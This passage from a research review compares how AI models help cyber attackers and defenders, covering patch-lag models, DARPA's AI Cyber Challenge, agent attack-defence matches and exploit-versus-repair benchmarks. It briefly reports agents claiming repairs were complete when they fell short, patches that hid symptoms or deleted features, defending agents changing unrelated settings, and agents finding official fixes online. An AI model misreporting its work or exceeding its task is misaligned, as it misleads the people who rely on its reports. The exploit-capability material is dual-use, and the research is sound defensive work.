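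A step with probability p takes 1/p weeks on average. The following times are the totals for all steps for a single flaw, excluding the route through the patch.

| AI model | Attacker's weeks to an exploit | Defender's weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

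Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to having fewer steps to complete, but they estimate that the defender finishes first with the two oldest models. The attacker overtakes the defender with newer models because the estimated weekly chance of building an exploit rises most, from 4% to 26%. When both sides switch from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview at the same time, the paper's measure of attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while total harm hardly changes.

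Landolt and colleagues focus mainly on giving the defender a head start. A defender with Mythos Preview ships its patch after 10.2 weeks on average, slightly ahead of an attacker with Opus 4.6. They calculate that the developer should keep the new model from attackers for 12 weeks when there is one flaw and 24 weeks when there are two. Both figures depend on a cost of delay that they chose.

The analysis does not consider a defender whose model is older than the attacker's, but its table shows roughly what would happen. If the attacker has Mythos Preview and the defender has Opus 4.6, the attacker is ready about six weeks before the patch ships, compared with three weeks when both have Mythos Preview. In either case, users then take another nine weeks to install the patch. One generation of lag therefore adds about three weeks, which is less than the installation time, provided the older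 model can find the flaw at all.

Installing patches was already the bottleneck in 2022, when Lohn and Jackson simulated exploit development and patching in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, using curves fitted to historical records. They calculated the share of machines exposed by multiplying the share still unpatched by the chance that an exploit existed. The simulation covers flaws that become public before a patch is ready, roughly one in five. The exposed share peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year.

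Lohn and Jackson then changed one delay at a time. According to their policy brief of the same name, writing patches instantly would reduce exposure on day 100 by about 20%, while writing exploits instantly would raise it by 60%. If AI did both, exposure would rise by 30%, because users would still install the patches slowly. The most effective change was to make installation five times faster, which also helps a defender whatever AI it has. The brief gives the resulting cut in exposure on day 100 as "400 percent", which is impossible, but the equations imply a fall from about 38% of machines to about 10%.

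In Lohn and Jackson's model, the rate at which flaws are discovered falls over time as t^(−α). Simple fuzzers have an α of 2 to 4 and run out of flaws they can find, while the combined participants in a bug bounty programme have an α of about 0.4 and never do. Lohn and Jackson recommend tools that search faster over tools that keep finding new kinds of flaw, which could produce more flaws than defenders can handle. This advice is less convincing for a weaker defender, because avoiding tools that find new kinds of flaw does not stop an attacker from using them.

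### Whether repair can catch up, and whether it deters

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask when repeated testing and repair would be enough. They write about attacks on AI systems, such as instructions hidden in a document that an assistant reads, but their mathematics applies to any list of weaknesses. They assume that the defender really repairs every weakness it discovers, that later updates never undo a repair, and that each remaining weakness has at least some fixed chance ε of being discovered in every round.

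With N weaknesses, the chance that any remain after t rounds is then at most N × (1 − ε)^t. For 1,000 weaknesses and ε = 1%, about 1,150 rounds give 99% confidence that none remain. If the defender's AI is ten times worse at finding them, it needs about 11,500. A slower defender still finishes, as in the shared-pool search model, but the third assumption fails if there is a flaw the defender's AI cannot find. Repairs that sometimes fail also only slow the defender down, as long as failed attempts do no damage.

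Defenders can finish patching much sooner if each fix removes a whole family of weaknesses. Suppose 1,000 weaknesses fall into 50 equal families and each round tests one weakness at random. Fixing all of them one at a time takes about 7,500 rounds on average, but only about 225 if each fix removes a whole family. Such a fix can also remove weaknesses that the defender would never have found.

If new features keep introducing vulnerabilities, the guarantee is weaker. The defender eventually repairs each one, but at any given time some may still be open for an attacker to exploit.

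The second half of the paper asks whether a defender can make attack unprofitable instead. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits itself first and the other responds after seeing the choice. Here the defender chooses how fast it discovers a weakness (m) and how fast it repairs one after a break-in (μ). The attacker then decides how much to spend on searching. If each unit of search costs c and adds r to the attacker's discovery rate, and a break-in is worth v per unit of time, the attacker gives up when

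m × μ ≥ v × r / c

The first small unit of search has about an r/m chance of winning the race, and the prize lasts 1/μ on average, so that unit is worth v × r / (m × μ). The attacker doesn't start if this is less than c.

Because the condition multiplies the two rates, a defender can make up for poor discovery with fast repair. If a better AI triples the attacker's r, repairing three times as fast restores deterrence without any improvement in the defender's AI. But the defender has to notice a break-in before repairing it, so no repair speed is enough if m is zero. Deterrence may also cost more than it saves. In one of the paper's examples, where attacks are very cheap, the best plan tolerates them and puts all new spending into faster repair. The expected time under compromise is then 0.30 units, compared with 0.79 if the spending goes to discovery alone. Majumdar and Chavan chose these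 values for illustration.

### Who falls behind when a developer withholds a model

A defender often has the weaker AI because a developer has restricted the stronger one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares restricted access, early access for chosen defenders, and two kinds of open-weight release, one with safeguards and one with almost none. In the paper's model, restricting an AI delays only those who can't get an equivalent elsewhere. A state or a large criminal group may steal the AI, copy its abilities or use a foreign one, while a small software project may have to wait.

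Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. Restriction therefore leaves the defenders about four months behind. After a year, 61% of the attackers have a substitute but only 50% of the defenders, so a release at that point would help a larger share of the defenders. It would also help opportunistic attackers, who had no other way to get one, and nobody could recall the published copies.

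Early access works only if the chosen defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the period lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

A long head start helps defenders little if they are slow to use it. With μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, a year of early access succeeds only 11% of the time, and unlimited early access would barely raise that figure. Under Commey's main assumptions (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), half a year succeeds 60% of the time.

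The ranking of policies is less informative. Open release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of the combinations Commey tried, and early access in 31.3%, but these shares depend on the ranges tested. Restricted access was best in 7.7% of cases when the ranges were narrow and in 32.3% when they were wide.

### How large a lag the models allow

The conditions in Cosandal and colleagues' model can be expressed as a lag. Suppose AI multiplies the attackers' speed by x and the defender's discovery and patching speeds by y, and both multipliers double every six months. With the baseline rates, once the multipliers are large, the defender must meet one of these conditions.

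| What AI speeds up for attackers | Condition for a finite average | Position the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering only | y > 1.6x | at least 4 months ahead |
| Gathering and finishing | y > 0.6x | at most 4.4 months behind |
| Both, and new flaws also arrive x times faster | y > 0.95x | at most 2 weeks behind |

The figures in months are proportional to the assumed doubling time, and the baseline rates are only illustrative. But the differences between the rows come from assumptions that the paper leaves open, and these assumptions determine whether the defender can tolerate any lag at all.

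All three rows also assume that the defender can find every flaw. If it can't find some flaws until it gets a better model, the harm from waiting depends on how fast the number of attackers grows. Over twelve weeks, that number grows about sixfold at a rate of 0.15 a week and about 700-fold at 0.55.

Researchers have data on patching delays and on how many months weaker models trail stronger ones in tests, but these data don't show how long a particular attacker or defender takes to put a new model to use. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, including the time each side needs to obtain a substitute, the time from access to working protection, and the harm done by attackers who would gain the capability only through a public release. The search models add another, the share of flaws that a given AI cannot find. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), whose model multiplies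 the chances of getting past successive layers of defence, concedes that its variables probably can't be measured cleanly even in principle. Growth in the number of attackers who know of a secret flaw may be the hardest to estimate, since they have good reason to hide how many of them there are.

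## Competitions in which AI systems both find and fix flaws

The models discussed so far depend on assumed rates. Competitions can measure how well the same AI system finds and fixes flaws in the same code. When organisers plant the flaws, they also know how many each system missed. The largest such contest, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), had no attacking side. In a much smaller set of contests, reported in October 2025, AI agents attacked and defended machines at the same time.

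### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

Forty-two teams entered AIxCC. The top seven at the August 2024 semifinal each won $2 million (DARPA, 2024) and had a year to improve their systems before the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest analysis of the final in *SoK*. Some of them belonged to the winning team or to Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers.

The final ran for about 143 hours, and no human could help the systems. It had 48 scored challenges based on 24 open-source projects, including the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox. The challenges contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand in the style of past vulnerabilities, so that a language model could not have memorised the answers. In 16 challenges a system had 12 hours to search a whole program, and in the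 other 32 it had six hours to check a recent change. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a correct patch up to 6. Teams could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether a warning from a conventional code scanner was real, and gain or lose up to 7 by grouping findings about the same flaw. The value of proofs, patches and judgements fell steadily to half by the deadline, so a patch submitted halfway through was worth 4.5 points.

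The organisers then multiplied a team's total for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of its submissions that were accurate. This penalty was mild, since a team lost only 6% if half its submissions were inaccurate and 13% if 60% were.

The test for patches was stricter. A patch had to stop every proof of vulnerability that any team or the organisers had produced for that flaw, so blocking a single input was not enough.

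### How the systems worked

Most systems searched for flaws in two ways at once. One was fuzzing, with language models writing small programs to generate good starting inputs. In the other, AI agents read the code, listed suspicious places and tried to write an input that would trigger each suspected flaw. The agents' failed attempts gave the fuzzer new inputs to alter, and in some systems the agents could see which code the fuzzer had reached.

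Once a system had a proof, it tried to identify the cause, wrote a change, rebuilt the program and ran the proof again. Nearly all systems also ran the project's own tests, and most let the model learn from failed attempts. Three used a language model to review some or all patches, and two briefly fuzzed the repaired program.

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, combined many search methods with eight patching agents. Trail of Bits divided the work into small fixed steps and avoided the most powerful reasoning models. Theori left most decisions to AI agents, while 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on conventional fuzzing. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' counts, which include real flaws as well as planted ones. The organisers credited a patch if it was correct and did not duplicate another.

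| Team | Flaws found | Patches credited | Spending | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,000 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 of 24 | $40,000 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 of 63 | $32,000 | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 of 60 | $75,000 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 of 11 | $58,000 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 of 4 | $40,000 | 105.0 |
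| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 of 3 | $8,000 | 9.6 |

### What decided the results

The ranking mostly reflects reliability. The final had seven phases, and Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third and Theori's after the fourth. Team Atlanta kept scoring until the end, although it lost every challenge based on the Java library POI because of a fault. 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 flaws but received credit for only three repairs because of a bug in its software for submitting patches. Theori would have come second without a 16.3-point accuracy penalty. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

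To test how hard the planted flaws were to find, an ordinary fuzzer was run on the relevant parts of each program for up to six hours. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, with 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. This helps explain how 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many flaws as the winner, Team Atlanta, while spending about $1,100 on language models compared with Team Atlanta's $29,400.

Language models helped most where fuzzing failed. The teams found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java. Triggering many of these required an input in a strict format, or one that would still work after the program had decompressed or decoded it. Fifteen of the 22 were in recent changes, which narrowed the search. A defender who reviews new code before release has the same advantage.

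Some flaws were hard to find for reasons that a better model alone might not fix. Only Trail of Bits handled an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d, which required a detector other than AddressSanitizer because AddressSanitizer does not detect that kind of error. In PDFBox, one easily triggered flaw made the program hang so often that the search could not reach two others. Fixing the first flaw and searching again might have exposed them, but no system tried this. Triggering two flaws in curl required encryption or similar calculations, which the models kept getting wrong.

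The results offer some hope to a defender without the best model. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* lists o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3 as the models Team Atlanta used most. o4-mini is a small model, and GPT-4o was already more than a year old. But no team ran the same system with both a weaker and a stronger model, and the effect of the models can't be separated from that of the engineering in the breakdowns.

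Together the seven teams found 54 planted flaws, but the winner, Team Atlanta, correctly patched at most 31 of them. If Team Atlanta had been the only defender, an attacker with the combined abilities of all seven systems would have had at least 23 flaws left to exploit.

### Finding improved more than fixing

In the semifinal, nearly 40 systems searched five programs: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite, and the Java programs Jenkins and Tika. In the figures below, a flaw counts as found or patched if at least one team managed it.

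| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Share of found flaws that were patched | 68% | 80% |
| Found but not patched | 7 | 11 |
| Never found | 37 | 9 |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

DARPA's publications give different results for the final. Carney's slides give the share of planted flaws that teams found as 77%, or 54 of the 70 that the organisers first counted. The organisers later corrected the total to 63, and an editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) raises the share to 86%. The corrected announcement also gives the share patched as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but the 43 flaws that teams patched were 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those identified.

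Between the two rounds, the share of flaws that teams found more than doubled, while the share of found flaws that they patched rose by about a sixth. Patching had less room to improve, so comparing failure rates is fairer. The share of flaws that every team missed fell from 63% to 14%, a factor of more than four, while the share of found flaws left unpatched fell from 32% to 20%, a factor of about 1.6. The improvement in patching may be luck, because if teams had been equally likely to patch a found flaw in both rounds, a gap this large would still appear more than a quarter of the time.

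Teams had not found most of the flaws that remained open in the semifinal. In the final, more of the open flaws had been found but not correctly repaired. This is some evidence that repair becomes the bottleneck as AI improves.

However, the two rounds are not strictly comparable. They used different programs and flaws, and the final's checks of recent changes showed systems where to look. In Wireshark, systemd and the proxy program shadowsocks-libev, which held 21 of the 63 flaws, the organisers made most of the flaws easy to find because they wanted to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. That would make finding appear to improve faster than it did. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for a patch only if it had also produced its own proof. The organisers dropped this rule because it penalised systems that were better at patching than at finding. On the other hand, the semifinal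 combined the finds of almost six times as many systems, which should have made its totals look better.

### What a correct patch costs

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task, but Carney's slides count any proof, patch, scanner judgement or grouping as a success, not just a repaired flaw. The figure also seems to include many duplicates. At $152 each, the teams' $359,000 in spending would mean about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' data imply only about 430 without duplicates. Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw before its system crashed. Dividing the total spending by the 99 credited patches gives about $3,600 per patch, including the cost of finding the flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported validated findings and patches for 948 Linux kernel flaws at $1.2 million in model fees, or about $1,300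 each.

Checking patches may take more work than writing them. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, the organisers' proofs for the planted flaws. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, for about $120 in model fees. Human reviewers rejected 20 of them. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, some fixed only one route to the flaw, and others changed what the program did. Reviewing these patches and those of a second agent took two person-weeks.

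The winner, Team Atlanta, had the same problem. According to *ATLANTIS*, the patches it submitted for 42 flaws had passed its own tests, but the organisers credited 31 after inspecting them by hand. A defender who trusted those tests would have believed the other 11 flaws were fixed.

### Real flaws found in the final

By DARPA's count, the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java. Teams patched 11 of the Java flaws but none of the C flaws. The maintainers of systemd had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. The programming language can't fully explain the difference in patching, because teams were about equally successful with planted flaws in C and Java.

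Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. Of the 15 in Java, 14 made the program run out of memory or stack space, which can stop a service but does not usually let an attacker take it over. The C flaws included writes or reads past the end of a buffer, which can be much more serious.

Some of the findings were not vulnerabilities by the projects' own standards. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* describes how the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund had specialists reproduce the real findings before anyone reported them to maintainers. The specialists confirmed 27. But the POI project, for example, warns users to expect any kind of exception when its software processes a document, so a document that causes one does not reveal a security flaw. The high patch rate in Java is therefore weaker evidence about security than it appears.

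### Fixes in software people use

After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. When this follow-up ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA had awarded $830,000 of the money.

Cybersecurity Dive does not give the number of fixes that maintainers accepted, but two teams' results give some indication. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* lists 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, and Woeste reports that nine were fixed and eight more confirmed, with repairs under way. Together, the teams reported 87 flaws, of which 45 were fixed. The 87 flaws exceed the official total of 83, so the two lists must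 include work outside the follow-up. The lists also don't show how many maintainers used the AI's patch rather than writing their own.

All seven teams released their systems free of charge, which should help defenders who can't pay for the best AI. But *OSS-CRS* found that more than half a year after the contest, other people could hardly use them. The systems depended on the contest's cloud setup, which no longer existed, and Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. After the OSS-CRS developers adapted Atlantis to run without the cloud, it found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, including three high-severity ones.

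Organisations were also slow to adopt the systems. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators. Some potential users thought their own security staff were enough, and others could not get permission.

### Attack and defence on identical machines

AIxCC had no attacker to test whether the repaired programs were safe. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) had AI teams attack each other in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for security specialists. In each 15-minute match, each team received its own copy of the same vulnerable machine. It ran one agent to defend that copy and another to break into its opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrator access, while the attacking agent knew only its target's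 network address.

| Result | Team runs (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept all services available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender patched, kept all services available and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence succeeded almost twice as often as attack under the loosest definition of success, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). Under the two stricter definitions, the difference was not statistically significant. The sample is too small to support Balassone and colleagues' description of this result as near-parity. When defenders also had to keep their services available, the data were consistent with anything from a 14-point lead for defence to a 22-point lead for attack.

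The definitions also measure different things. A defender could count as successful after patching one flaw while others remained open, and the attacker needed only one open flaw. But attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, so the 15.2% figure doesn't mean that they won the remaining matches. In most of those 33 cases, the defender had either patched nothing or disrupted a service.

The individual match results cast doubt on how much the patches helped. Attackers got into eight of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something, and into five of the 21 whose defenders had not. Patching may still have helped, since easy flaws are more likely to be both patched and attacked, and some break-ins may have come before the patch. But the results do show that the 54.3% figure is a poor measure of safety. Patching also seems to have disrupted services, as 14 of the 25 patched machines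 lost points for unavailable services, compared with seven of the 21 others. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents.

Since both sides used Claude Sonnet 4, the matches cannot show how a defender would fare with an older or less capable model. The defending agent could probably have found most of the flaws that the attacking agent could, and it had better access to the machine. The matches therefore largely exclude flaws that only the attacker can find, which do the most damage in the two-searcher model. To measure the effect of a lag, researchers would have to keep the defender's model fixed while giving the attacker newer ones. They would also need longer matches, because 15 minutes may not be enough for a stronger attacker to finish a multi-step attack. Only one of the 46 teams gained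 full control of its opponent's machine.

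## Tests that set attack against repair on the same flaw

Researchers can compare older and newer models more simply than in a contest by giving each the same known flaw to attack and, separately, to repair. If newer models gain more at one of the two tasks, progress in AI favours the side that depends on that task.

### 209 flaws, attacked and repaired

The most direct comparison is in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, which Heldt, Turk and colleagues published in October 2026. They ran three combinations of model and harness on each of 209 publicly disclosed memory flaws. The AI received the same crash diagnostics whether it was attacking or repairing. An attack succeeded if the AI's input reproduced the observable signs of the exploit. A repair succeeded if the patched program could be built and no longer showed those signs.

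| Model and harness | Attacks | Repairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) | 14 more repairs |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) | 23 more attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) | 47 more attacks |

The two OpenAI models ran in the same harness. Failed attacks fell from 48 with GPT-5.3-Codex to eight with the newer GPT-5.5, while failed repairs fell only from 34 to 31. The success rate for attacks therefore rose by 17.7 percentage points more than the rate for repairs (95% interval 9 to 26), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly better at repair than at attack, but that gap could be chance.

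Opus 4.7 ran in a different harness, so its results can't be added to this comparison, but they show how uneven repair can be. Opus 4.7 successfully attacked all 20 flaws in which the program keeps using memory it has already released, and it repaired 11 of them.

"Attack" here means reproducing a crash from a description of it. Somebody had already found each flaw, so the results don't measure how well a model finds flaws. Reproducing a crash is also closer to a proof of vulnerability than to a break-in. *CyberBinGym* (2026) measured both on 20 tasks in which OpenAI's agent Codex started from a patch. Codex recovered the flaw in 68.3% of its runs but built a working exploit in only 11.7%. In *ExploitGym* (2026), agents had two hours to turn given flaws into real attacks. With standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Switching the defences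 on lowered the success rates substantially. GPT-5.5's 96% in the paired test therefore doesn't mean that it can turn nearly every flaw into a break-in.

### Flaws without a published fix

Models may have seen the fixes for disclosed flaws during training. Heldt and colleagues therefore built five more test environments whose flaws had no public description or fix. Some contained flaws they had reported privately and the maintainers had not yet patched, and one was a protocol variant they constructed themselves. Seven systems could earn partial credit between 0 and 1 on each task. Repairs also had to keep the program working.

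| Environment | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Attack scores were 0.16 higher than repair scores on average, but the average covers only five environments, which the researchers chose because they knew the software well, so it is weak evidence. It is more interesting that no system earned any credit for a repair in C and D0, although some could exploit the flaw.

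A model's score on one task also did not reliably predict its score on the other. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, and Qwen3.8 Max scored 0.53 and zero. GPT-5.6 Sol did better at repair, scoring 0.13 for attack and 0.23 for repair. In a separate experiment, the newer GPT-6 Sol scored 0.07 higher for repair than for attack across 15 matched pairs, but that difference came entirely from environment A. With environment A excluded, it scored 0.17 higher for attack.

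On cryptographic tasks, repair scored higher than attack in both environments, by 0.60 and 0.20 across six systems. In the first environment, agents scored 0 for attacking programs that used a broken or risky algorithm and 0.75 for repairing them. This is plausibly because a repair can swap in a standard algorithm, while an attack requires long, exact calculations. The AIxCC systems failed on two flaws in curl that required similar calculations. Whether attack or repair is easier therefore depends partly on the kind of flaw.

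### Whether finding is the hard part of fixing

In all these tests, the defender is given a flaw that somebody else has already found. Experiments on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money, suggest how much this helps. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test built from about 120 flaws that auditors had found in such programs. Agents have to detect the flaws, patch them without breaking the contract, or exploit them to drain its funds.

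GPT-5.3-Codex fixed 41.5% of the flaws, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. In another experiment, GPT-5.2, an earlier model, scored 90.2% on patching after the EVMbench researchers told it which mechanism was broken. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that score and quotes the researchers' conclusion that patching was hard mainly because finding the flaws was hard. The gap of almost 50 points is too large to dismiss, even though the two scores belong to different models and may cover different tasks.

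Hints also helped attackers in the EVMbench experiments, raising one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. Peng and colleagues, however, dispute that discovery is attackers' main obstacle. They collected 22 real attacks on smart contracts that took place after every model they tested had been released. The best agent found 13 of the 20 flaws they could grade it on. But five agents produced no profitable exploits in 110 attempts, even with six hours for each. This is good evidence that knowing about a flaw was not enough for an attacker using the models of early 2026. It doesn't bear on repair, which they did not test.

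About 36 of EVMbench's 40 code collections were public before August 2025, so the models may have learned some of the answers. The auditing company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data and found that at least four of the flaws labelled "high severity" could not be exploited in practice.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), an older test, found a similar pattern using 40 flaws that had earned their finders between $10 and $30,485. With up to three attempts, OpenAI's o3 model in Codex found 12.5% of the flaws without help. When it was told which flaw to work on, it exploited 47.5% and patched 90%. Repairing known flaws already looked much closer to solved in May 2025 than finding them.

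The results on unpublished flaws suggest the opposite. When Heldt and colleagues added hints about where in the code to look, repair scores rose by 0.11 to 0.19 in three environments and stayed the same in the other two. Smart contracts are usually much shorter than browsers or operating systems, so a hint may leave less to work out in a smart contract.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) tested finding and fixing as a single job in *CWE-bench*. They put new flaws into real open-source programs and told agents what kinds of attacker to expect, but not what the flaws were or where. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired the program in 67.1% of its attempts, at $1.85 per attempt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 57.6%, at $0.04 per attempt. With four attempts per program, DeepSeek produced at least one good repair for 73.6% of the programs, at about $0.16 per program. A defender using this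 approach would have to identify a good patch among the four.

### Removing a flaw or suppressing its symptom

A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows why that is harder than it sounds. Mruby's compiler translates the user's program, and its virtual machine runs the result. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into a list, but a wrong number in one condition sometimes prevented this. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it should not have accessed.

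The crash occurred in the virtual machine, but the mistake was in the compiler, which the maintainers corrected. An AI agent instead added a check in the virtual machine at the point of the crash. This stopped the reported crash but left the compiler's mistake in place, so similar calls could still trigger the same error through other routines. Some programs would also silently run with the wrong arguments.

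Many tests can't detect the difference. For example, *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted a patch as successful if it compiled and passed the existing exploit tests. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes the mruby case, examined an older benchmark of 300 flaws, which accepts any patch that stops one supplied input from causing a crash. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of that benchmark's tasks.

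They found two reasons to distrust that score. On average, a quarter of the patches from three leading agents closely resembled the developers' fix, published years before, so the models may have remembered the answer. The agents also tended to edit the code nearest the crash. In 92 tasks the developers had fixed the flaw elsewhere, but 64% of Codex's patches for these tasks changed functions listed in the crash report.

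Shen and colleagues then built a harder test from 213 flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and changed the surrounding code so that a memorised patch would no longer fit. They also used fuzzing to find more inputs that trigger the same flaw. A patch had to stop all of these inputs from triggering it, produce the same results as a correct fix on harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests.

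| Agent | Stops the original input | Stops related inputs | Preserves correct behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenHands | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

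GPT-5's patches stopped the original input almost as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but GPT-5 solved far fewer tasks. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original input but failed a stricter test, 41 had the same weakness as the mruby patch. They added a local check near the crash but left other routes to the flaw open. Other agents deleted the feature that contained the flaw. One patch for nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, removed the whole block of code that read details of encrypted connections.

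Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task lifted Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any of the 11 agents. Even the strict score slightly overstates success, because a manual review found that 7.1% of Codex's accepted patches left part of the cause in place.

A defender facing a new flaw can't use these stricter checks, because they require a version of the program that already has a correct fix. Shen and colleagues compared the patched program with such a version to judge whether it behaved properly. The agents' own judgement is a poor substitute. In Heldt and colleagues' unpublished environments, agents reported as complete 12 repairs with known scores, and nine of them fell short of full credit.

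When maintainers fix a flaw, they often write a test of how they think the program should behave. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected such tests for 112 past bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust programs. They ran three Claude models in the same harness and checked each patch twice.

| Model | Stops the known exploit | Passes the developers' test |
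|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

From the oldest model to the newest, the score on the developers' tests rose by 16.9 points and the score on the exploit test by 12.5. These figures don't quite support Le and colleagues' claim that the score on the developers' tests improved much more slowly. Only the failure rates fit that description, since failures fell by 30% on the developers' tests and by more than half on the exploit test.

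A patch that fails the developers' test may still be secure. In one example, a PHP function that produces a range of values could crash when given inputs of different types. A cautious patch that rejects such inputs stops the crash, but it also rejects a mixture of numbers and text that PHP deliberately allows. Maintainers would have good reason to refuse this patch, even though it prevents attackers from exploiting the original flaw.

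The test setup can also change the scores. The agent stopped 72% of C and C++ exploits without instructions for building and testing the program, and 92% with them. In trial runs with fewer restrictions, one agent looked up the official fix on the web and another found an earlier version of it in the project's history.

### Attacking the repaired program

Heldt and colleagues examined 524 intervals between changes to a program during which the original exploit no longer worked. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other exploit that they tried still succeeded. Some of these intervals occurred while the defending agent was still working, so the figure is not a failure rate for finished patches.

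Heldt and colleagues also let an attacking agent respond to the defender's changes, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles. The attacker could read the new code, and it won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. The attacker also won if the repair failed to build or broke the program, so the result is less bad for defence than it sounds. They reviewed only five rounds in detail, so it is unclear how many of the 115 were real bypasses.

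*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of contest to repair programs. One agent writes a proof of vulnerability for a reported flaw, and a second agent patches the program until the proof no longer works. The first agent then studies the patched program and looks for another way to exploit the same flaw. Each new exploit that works becomes an additional test for the patch. The exchange lasts up to four rounds.

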